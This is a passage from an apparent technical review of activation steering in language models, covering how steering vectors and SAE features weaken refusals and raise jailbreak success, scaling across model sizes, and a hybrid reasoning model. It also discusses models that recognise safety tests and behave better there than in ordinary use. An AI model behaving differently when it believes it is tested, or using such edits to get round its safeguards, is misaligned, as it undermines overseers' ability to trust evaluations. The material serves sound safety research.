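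To test the idea, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of the edited and unedited models at each point in the same answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests. This fits the idea, but later tokens are often easy to predict from the text before them, so two models would tend to agree more there even if the idea were wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also present evidence from activations. If a safeguard depends on a score w·h that measures how harmful a request looks, adding α·v changes the score by α(w·v). If the score drops far enough, later layers process a harmful request as harmless. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side after either edit. But the researchers drew the boundary on the map rather than among the original activations, and such maps distort distances.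 The 60% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many requests crossed a boundary the model uses.

Goyal and Daumé's results may differ from Xiong and colleagues' because the two teams tuned their edits differently. Goyal and Daumé rejected strengths that made the model answer more harmful requests, while Xiong and colleagues built their edits for usefulness alone. In a preliminary study, Xiong and colleagues added harmful requests to the examples behind the compliance edit, which reduced the safety loss and kept the benefit. Testing refusals during tuning therefore seems worthwhile, though Goyal and Daumé's jailbreak results show that it isn't enough.

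### Overlap with the refusal direction

An edit can also strengthen refusals by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and coordination with other AI systems, on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

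Depending on the vector, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically under 15 points. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, which is unsurprising because both could make a model more agreeable. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak, which is hard to explain from what the behaviour means. Applying the vectors in the opposite direction roughly reversed the effects.

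Li and colleagues excluded incomprehensible answers from their success rates, and in nearly all their tests fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible. Such answers therefore can't account for the apparent safety gains.

They explain this with the refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which a model's tendency to refuse varies. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against this direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it. For one kind of jailbreak, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on the success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models and 0.15 in the sixth, Qwen 2.5 3B. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern also held in all six models for another kind of jailbreak and for requests without one.

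If the overlap causes the effect, removing it should restore safety. To test this, Li and colleagues took the earlier formula for removing a direction and applied it to the steering vector v, with r as the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v·r)r.

The corrected vector no longer pushes against refusal at that layer but keeps the rest of the edit.

This correction reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreak success by an average of 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The remaining effect is surprisingly large given correlations above 0.9. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so the vectors can still affect the others after a correction for one, and that later layers may recreate the overlap. Alternatively, the overlap may mostly reflect some broader difference between the vectors. Cosine similarity looks useful for spotting risky vectors, but subtracting the overlap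 won't make them safe.

A vector along the refusal direction also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while a vector in the opposite direction reduced them. An edit that appears to improve safety may therefore just make the model more likely to refuse any request.

Li and colleagues' results don't support their claim that general ability was virtually unchanged. Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy rose by as much as 12.3 points, from 46.1% to 58.4%, which is hardly a harm but is a large change in an ability that the edit was not meant to affect. Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell in all six edited conditions, by 3.6 to 8.5 points, from 59.6% to as low as 51.1%.

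Some of the scores that stayed constant are uninformative. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU without edits and with each edit, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models got the same score in every condition, to the last published digit. The edits may have had almost no chance to affect the answers on that test, as happened with MMLU in Bhandari and Wade's experiments.

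### Which safety properties move together

Refusal is only one part of safety. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects across 17 datasets on harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgment. They applied five editing methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, targeting harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and scored the models on the areas they had not targeted.

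They summarise the side effects in a measure called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (edited score − unedited score)²),

where the average covers the datasets outside the edit's target. If three scores change by +6, 0 and −6 points, entanglement is √24 ≈ 4.9. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that an improvement counts as much as a loss. The measure shows how much an edit disturbs a model, and only the individual scores show whether the model got worse.

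Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgment. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement always below 2%. However, Siu and colleagues measured reasoning with multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage that builds up over a long answer.

| Purpose of the edit | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations increased. Explicit bias and moral judgment got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen |
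| Reducing hallucination | Political views moved left in Gemma and right in Llama |
| Reducing bias | Hallucination rates shifted unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In one Qwen setting, less implicit bias came with more explicit bias |

These results give little support to the idea of a single direction from safe to unsafe. A model that starts answering harmful requests doesn't necessarily become more prejudiced. In Llama and Qwen, one edit that weakened refusals even made the models less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewriting it. (The next section takes up social-bias edits in pretrained and fine-tuned models.)

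An edit's side effects depend on the method used as well as the behavior targeted. Two edits reduced unsupported claims by Llama, but the vector from principal components also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while CAA increased them. The results of auditing one edit therefore don't carry over to another with the same purpose.

Siu and colleagues also rank the edits by effectiveness divided by entanglement, which can favour weak edits. Some bias edits scored well because they had small side effects, though they achieved little. They misinterpret negative ratios as cases where side effects outweighed the improvement. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that the edit worsened the behaviour it was meant to improve.

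Gating an edit, so that it acts only on prompts that resemble its target, usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects. Gating didn't work well for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary requests used to set the gate, so the gate opened too often. Even with gating, one hallucination edit made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgment.

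### Whether an interpretable edit is a safe one

Some people consider activation editing safer than fine-tuning because it is easier to inspect. The developer picks a direction with a recognisable meaning, controls the strength of the edit and can switch it off. This argument seems especially strong for SAE features, since many have clear labels.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) challenges this view, and Xiong and colleagues cite it as evidence of how fragile safety is. Korznikov and colleagues added directions with no intended connection to safety to models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then gave the models 100 harmful requests. Random directions raised the share of these requests that the models answered from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. SAE features raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. Some of the most harmful features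 had innocent labels, such as "Portugal" and "brand identity".

Of 1,000 features tested, 353 made a model answer at least five of the 100 requests, and the worst one made it answer 35. Of 1,000 random directions, 387 made it answer at least five, so by this count the labelled features were about as dangerous as random directions. That is enough to undermine the argument from interpretability, because a label describes only when a feature is active, and not everything that later layers will do when someone adds a large amount of it.

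Accidental overlap with the refusal direction is unlikely to explain these results. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost none of the push lies along the refusal direction. The features also broke refusals on different requests, whereas a general weakening of refusal should affect many of the same ones. This is consistent with the findings of Li and colleagues, whose correction also left most of the effect in place. A vector can do harm without overlapping with the refusal direction, though overlap can make it more dangerous.

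Interpretability helps a developer choose a direction to try and investigate a failure afterwards. Edits are also easy to undo, which limits the harm once someone notices it. But neither advantage reveals the harm, and a short safety test can easily miss it. If an edit breaks refusals on 5% of harmful requests, a test of ten harmful requests will show no failures about 60% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating an edit like any other change to a deployed model. They suggest running safety tests and automated attacks on the edited model, comparing the results with the unedited model's, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

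## How the effect changes with model size and base model

Most of the edits described so far act on models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. On a bigger model, the same edit may change behaviour less, do less damage, or raise task scores less, and any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a bigger model might need a stronger edit to change its tone but stay coherent under that edit.

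### How far an edit moves a larger model

The usual evidence that larger models resist editing comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, which applied CAA to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and offered a refusal and a compliant answer. The experimenters edited one layer at a time, trying every layer, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusal. They then fitted a curve,

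y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where y is the largest change and x is the model's size, taken here in billions of parameters. For the three models, the curve gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, or 21, 9 and 8 percentage points. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Beyond that the curve is flat, so it predicts a change of about 8 points for a model of any greater size.

A curve with three fitted constants can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so a close fit to three models doesn't show that the curve has the right shape. The curve also predicts an impossible change of more than 100 percentage points for models below about 2.3 billion parameters.

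The paper suggests that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows the edit. In all three models, the edit reduced refusals more than it increased them, which the paper attributes to safety training having already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models started closer to that maximum, the edit could not increase their refusals as much, which could explain part of the apparent size effect.

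An audit from August 2026 gives a different picture. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards 24 concepts, such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. They measured the change in

log p(target words) − log p(control words)

on neutral prompts, with words for Tokyo, for instance, as the control for Paris. They expressed strength as a fraction of the activation's length. For each model, they chose the layer and strength on some of the concepts and measured the effect on the others.

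| Family | Up to 4 billion | 8 to 14 billion | 24 billion and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.4 (0.6B), 17.2 (1.7B), 6.9 (4B) | 13.2 (8B), 13.1 (14B) | 4.9 (32B), 7.1 (72B) |
| Llama | 11.0 (1B), 13.1 (3B) | 11.0 (8B) | 4.5 (70B) |
| Phi | 29.4 (3.8B) | 17.8 (14B) | – |
| Mistral | – | 7.0 (8B) | 5.5 (24B) |
| Gemma 2 | – | 21.0 (9B) | 22.9 (27B) |

All five models in the last column had 95% intervals above zero, so large models respond to edits. If the effects are in natural logs, even the smallest, 4.5, makes the target words about 90 times more likely relative to the control words. The generated text may still look the same, because a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 11,000 will rarely appear.

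In some model families, the effect was much smaller in larger models, though still above zero. Llama's effect fell from 11.0 at 8 billion parameters to 4.5 at 70 billion, and Qwen3's fell from 13.1 at 14 billion to 4.9 at 32 billion. The researchers tried only six combinations of layer and strength on the largest models, compared with 15 on the main Qwen3 series, so they may have missed better settings. Gemma's effect didn't fall, even with the coarser search. The results therefore rule out a complete loss of the effect up to 72 billion parameters, but not a partial loss in some families.

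For the five Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues report a slope of +0.31 per doubling of size, with an interval of −0.11 to +0.73, and conclude that there is no significant trend. That interval reflects variation between concepts but not between models, and the five models' averages vary irregularly between 6.9 and 17.2. Treating each model as one data point gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, which is compatible with a steep rise or a steep fall.

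Other size comparisons also disagree. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* that activation edits became less effective with size in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They judged the text the models wrote instead of word probabilities. In the older Pythia family, the number of concepts Billa counted as steerable rose with size, from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

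### How easily a larger model breaks

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared CAA on Llama 3 Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The targets included personality traits, honesty and power seeking. On multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors, both models reached the same peak effect. The 8B model responded as intended up to a steering strength of 2, and the 70B model up to 6.

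On new questions that required written answers, coherence fell more slowly in the 70B model than in the smaller one as edit strength increased. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage. However, the edits had no obvious effect on the target behaviours in these answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much a useful edit would reduce coherence. Llama 3 70B Instruct, the larger of the two models tested, was also the judge and may have been biased towards its own style.

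On MMLU, however, editing harmed their larger model more than their smaller one. At a strength of 2, a vector built from a single pair of examples lowered the score by 31% in the 8B model and 60% in the 70B model, relative to the unedited scores. With 89 pairs, the 8B model's score rose by 4% and the 70B model's fell by 8%. The larger model did worse at all ten sample sizes tested, so its resistance to damage applies to judged coherence but not to exam questions.

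*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, reports that larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 broke before the edit made them give a false answer to "What type of bird is a caracara?" The caracara is a falcon, and the steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. The post measures how often the answer contained "owl" at each steering strength, and how many of five simple Python problems the model still solved.

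Smaller models had a range of editing strengths at which the bird answer was wrong but the coding still mostly worked. Larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. For two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, this range also narrowed as the models got larger.

The experiment is small, with each coding problem worth 20 percentage points and each vector taken from a single pair of words. In Hao and colleagues' MMLU results, single-pair vectors were especially damaging to a larger model, so a vector averaged over many pairs might have preserved the usable range. The post's author suspects that inducing a specific false fact is unusually difficult, and that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers.

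Larger models may also correct themselves more often. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the topic in 3.8% of cases while the edit was still active. Smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did so less often. Removing 26 SAE features connected with staying on topic reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Visible restarts are too rare to explain a large drop in the edit's effect, but the 3.8% excludes any corrections the model made without visibly restarting.

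### How these results could fit together

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study set the strength. In Hao and colleagues' tests, the useful range ended at a strength of 2 for the 8B model and 6 for the 70B model. Someone who tested both models only at 2 could conclude that the larger one responds less to editing, even though it reaches the same peak at a higher strength. The Llama 2 study could have made this mistake, because it set the strength in each model to the average length of the difference vectors and did not search for each model's best value.

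Poorly matched strengths can also produce the opposite trend. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer and the strength in raw units, and measured the effect by the probability of the first target token, the effect rose steadily with size across the Qwen3 models. The raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength.

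The choice of layer matters for the same reason. When the edit was fixed at two-thirds of the way through the Qwen3 models, the share of concepts that passed all the controls varied between 25% and 88%. With tuned settings, it stayed between 71% and 100%. The best layer was always about 80% of the way through, whereas edits to refusal in Llama 2 worked best at about 40%. This difference makes sense because the audit measured the probability of particular words, which is what late edits mostly change. Refusal may require an earlier edit, before the kind of answer is determined.

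The targets also differ. After a neutral prompt, little in a model's training works against the word "Paris", but safety training makes compliance with a harmful request less likely, and knowledge of a well-known fact makes the answer "owl" less likely. Larger models could be harder to steer away from trained behaviours and facts while remaining easy to steer towards a topic that conflicts with neither. This would reconcile much of the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly. A proper test would steer the same models towards all three kinds of target, tune the layer and strength for each, and compare the damage when the steering effect is equal.

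Larger models don't clearly gain less from activation editing on task scores. AUSteer mostly added one or two points on commonsense questions at 30 and 70 billion parameters, but these models started closer to 100%. On WinoGrande, it removed about 8% of the 70B model's errors and 5% of the errors made by the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The learned maths vectors that came close to full fine-tuning were all for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so those results don't show whether larger models gain less. The hybrid model described below improved a 32B model's maths score by more than 20 points, but only with help from a second model.

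### Differences between families

Models of similar size can respond very differently to activation editing. In the audit, the effect was 7.0 in Ministral 8B, 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.2 in Qwen3 8B and 21.0 in Gemma 2 9B. The Qwen3 model was only pretrained and the others were instruction-tuned, so some of this gap may come from training stage, but the effect still varies threefold among the three instruction-tuned models. Models also differ in how strongly they can be edited before they lose fluency. Sharma and colleagues found that a strength that did not harm Qwen's fluency ruined Mistral's.

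Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, made the widest comparison, with up to 36 models from 14 families and 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested whether an edit could replace worked examples in the prompt on 11 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation. They used two kinds of activation edit:

- A *function vector* adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten worked examples. The edit adds this vector to the residual stream when the model reads a prompt without examples.
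- A *task vector* is the activation at one layer after the model reads five worked examples. The edit puts it in place of the current activation instead of adding to it.

The table shows how many combinations of model and task came close to the accuracy of the unedited model with five examples in its prompt.

| Edit | Reached at least half of that accuracy | Reached at least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
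| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The search covered every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and between 2 and 1,024 attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result for each combination, which overstates how well the edits work, yet almost half the combinations still fell short of 90%. Function vectors were originally based on the assumption that a few heads carry most of the information about a task. A few heads were enough on some tasks, but Mistral 7B needed 128 before the vector helped with capital cities, and performance kept improving up to 512, half of all its heads.

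Model size did not explain the failures, although all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters worked reasonably well with task vectors. With function vectors, success showed almost no relation to size. The researchers also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, but found that none predicted which models would respond. The models also differ in training data and methods, and separating these causes would require model families trained to differ in only one respect.

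The study also covers DoLa, which compares next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one instead of editing activations. Its results show the same problem with generalising from one model family. DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B on one form of TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, but did not improve accuracy for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B.

An edit that works in one model family is worth trying in another, but it may give a different result, even after a new search for the layer and strength.

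### Pretrained and fine-tuned versions

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids some of these differences. Macocco and colleagues tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 3B. They tried to introduce 60 concepts into answers to general prompts such as "Tell a story", using CAA, Inference-Time Intervention and Linear AcT. Linear AcT learns a map from activations without a concept to activations with it. All three methods were far less effective on the instruction-tuned versions. When they did introduce the concept, the text became less fluent and followed the prompt less closely, partly because it repeated itself.

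Prompting and LoRA added concepts more successfully than activation edits did. Activation edits worked better for removing toxicity, so their weak results at adding concepts may not apply to every use.

The way Macocco and colleagues built the vectors could explain some of the gap between versions. They used finished sentences about each concept, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* found that vectors from answers without their prompts worked worst in instruction-tuned models. Vectors taken just before an answer might narrow the gap. Instruction tuning also trains a model to keep to the request, which may compete with steering toward an unrelated concept.

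Edits can still work on instruction-tuned models. In the audit, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B had the largest effect of any model above 14 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average after instruction tuning and similar training, while task vectors worked worse.

An edit may also affect different outputs in a pretrained model than in a fine-tuned version. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared edits meant to reduce social bias in both kinds of model. The edits suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

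An overall bias score can improve even when a model gives as many stereotypical answers as before. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 50 stereotypical answers, 30 that go against the stereotype and 20 that are unrelated to the question. Among the relevant answers, 62.5% are stereotypical. If an edit turns all the unrelated answers into answers against the stereotype, that share falls to 50% and the model looks unbiased, even though it still gives 50 stereotypical answers. Reporting the count for each kind of answer would reveal this.

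Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations cluster more around a few directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap and an edit aimed at one also affects others. If they are right, a vector that has few side effects in a pretrained model needs to be retested for side effects after any fine-tuning, even if it still changes the behaviour it targets.

### A reasoning-trained model that controls the edits

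Training for reasoning might teach a model new steps, or when to use steps it could already perform. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by building a hybrid in which a pretrained model writes the solution and its reasoning-trained counterpart determines when to edit the pretrained model's activations.

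The researchers first trained a small SAE on the reasoning-trained model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features represent kinds of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They then learned one steering vector per feature for the pretrained model. They trained these vectors at points in the reasoning-trained model's solutions where the two models preferred different next tokens, rewarding vectors that made the pretrained model choose the reasoning-trained model's token. At the same time, they trained a small network to set the strength of each edit.

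To solve a new problem, the hybrid repeats these steps:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token without an edit.
3. If they disagree, the SAE reads the reasoning-trained model's activation and picks the most active kind of reasoning.
4. The hybrid adds the matching vector to the pretrained model, about 37% of the way through its layers, and the edited model chooses the token.

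The researchers report how much of the gap between the two original models the hybrid closes:

share recovered = (hybrid − pretrained) / (reasoning-trained − pretrained).

The table gives this share and, in brackets, the scores of the pretrained model and the hybrid. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and QwQ had both kinds of training.

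| Reasoning-trained model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 83% (25.0 → 43.2) | 95% (27.3 → 36.2) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 71% (51.9 → 68.1) | 83% (39.1 → 55.2) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 88% (71.5 → 90.7) | 50% (63.9 → 75.7) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 94% (69.5 → 95.5) | 60% (61.1 → 81.8) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | −3% (74.0 → 73.5) | 6% (66.5 → 68.1) |
| R1-Distill 8B | −3% (45.6 → 44.0) | 1% (32.3 → 33.1) |
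| R1-Distill 14B | 22% (77.3 → 81.7) | 18% (63.4 → 69.5) |
| R1-Distill 32B | 32% (69.4 → 78.4) | 15% (61.0 → 66.4) |
| QwQ 32B | 29% (69.7 → 77.9) | 14% (60.9 → 66.3) |

On average, the hybrid recovered 84% of the gap on GSM8K and 72% on MATH500 for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 12% and 10% for the distilled models. It failed almost completely on the two smallest distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use what it knows, while distillation teaches it new ways to reason.

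The three 32B rows are the fairest comparison, because all three hybrids edit the same pretrained model, Qwen 2.5 32B. But the pretrained model also disagreed with some of the other models more often than with others. On GSM8K, the hybrid edited 11.5% of tokens for Open-Reasoner-Zero, 23.3% for R1-Distill and 28.6% for QwQ. A few vectors may be better at imitating a model that already writes like the pretrained one. The researchers acknowledge that their way of learning vectors may have suited the distilled models badly, which would also lower recovery, even if those models had learned no new kinds of reasoning.

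Some of the distilled models' scores look high. R1-Distill 1.5B scored 93.4% on MATH500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the 7B model in the same series scored 85.4% unedited in the SPARK experiments. If the true gap were smaller, the hybrid would have recovered a larger share of it, but its gain of 1.6 points would still be small.

Much of the credit for the successes belongs to the controller. The researchers removed one part of the system at a time in the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids, which recovered about 77% of the gap when complete, averaged over GSM8K and MATH500:

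- With the kind of reasoning chosen at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. About two thirds or more of the benefit therefore depended on choosing the right vector.
- With edits at random positions, it fell to −8% in the smaller hybrid and 28% in the larger one.
- With random vectors in place of the learned ones, it fell below zero in both, so good timing could not make up for meaningless directions.

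Such sparse edits could carry enough information to specify a short answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they cannot carry enough to produce correct answers token by token. If the hybrid edits 7% of a 300-token solution, it makes 21 choices among up to 15 vectors. Those choices could carry about 80 bits of information, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. The small number of edits therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the controller passes on its answers, but this calculation doesn't show that it does.

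The hybrid is useful for studying training, but it doesn't save compute, because it has to run the reasoning-trained model throughout. That model alone also scored higher in every row of the table. The results support the earlier evidence from learned maths vectors that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. They don't show that the pretrained model could tell when to use those abilities by itself, which is a large part of reasoning well.

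### Evidence from frontier models

The models in these studies all have open weights, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Evidence about the most capable commercial models has to come mostly from their developers, who control access to the activations.

In Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes how the model kept mentioning the bridge where it didn't belong. This shows that an edit can strongly change a large commercial model, but the edit was deliberately extreme, and its effect is weak evidence that edits can improve useful work.

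Developers have a more practical reason to edit their models before release. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and an edit might suppress that recognition. The forum post argues that this resembles its caracara experiment, because the edit has to make a model accept something false. Its author still believes that more elaborate edits, such as removing SAE features, work on recent Claude models, but offers no measurements.

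Even a developer's report of success would be hard to compare with the size studies, because developers often don't publish parameter counts and outsiders can't repeat the edit or try a random vector at the same strength. When an edit hides signs of a test, the model's behaviour may change because it no longer recognises the test, or because the edit weakened its safeguards directly, as edits with harmless aims did in the previous section. A random-vector control and a check on refusals outside the test would help distinguish these explanations.
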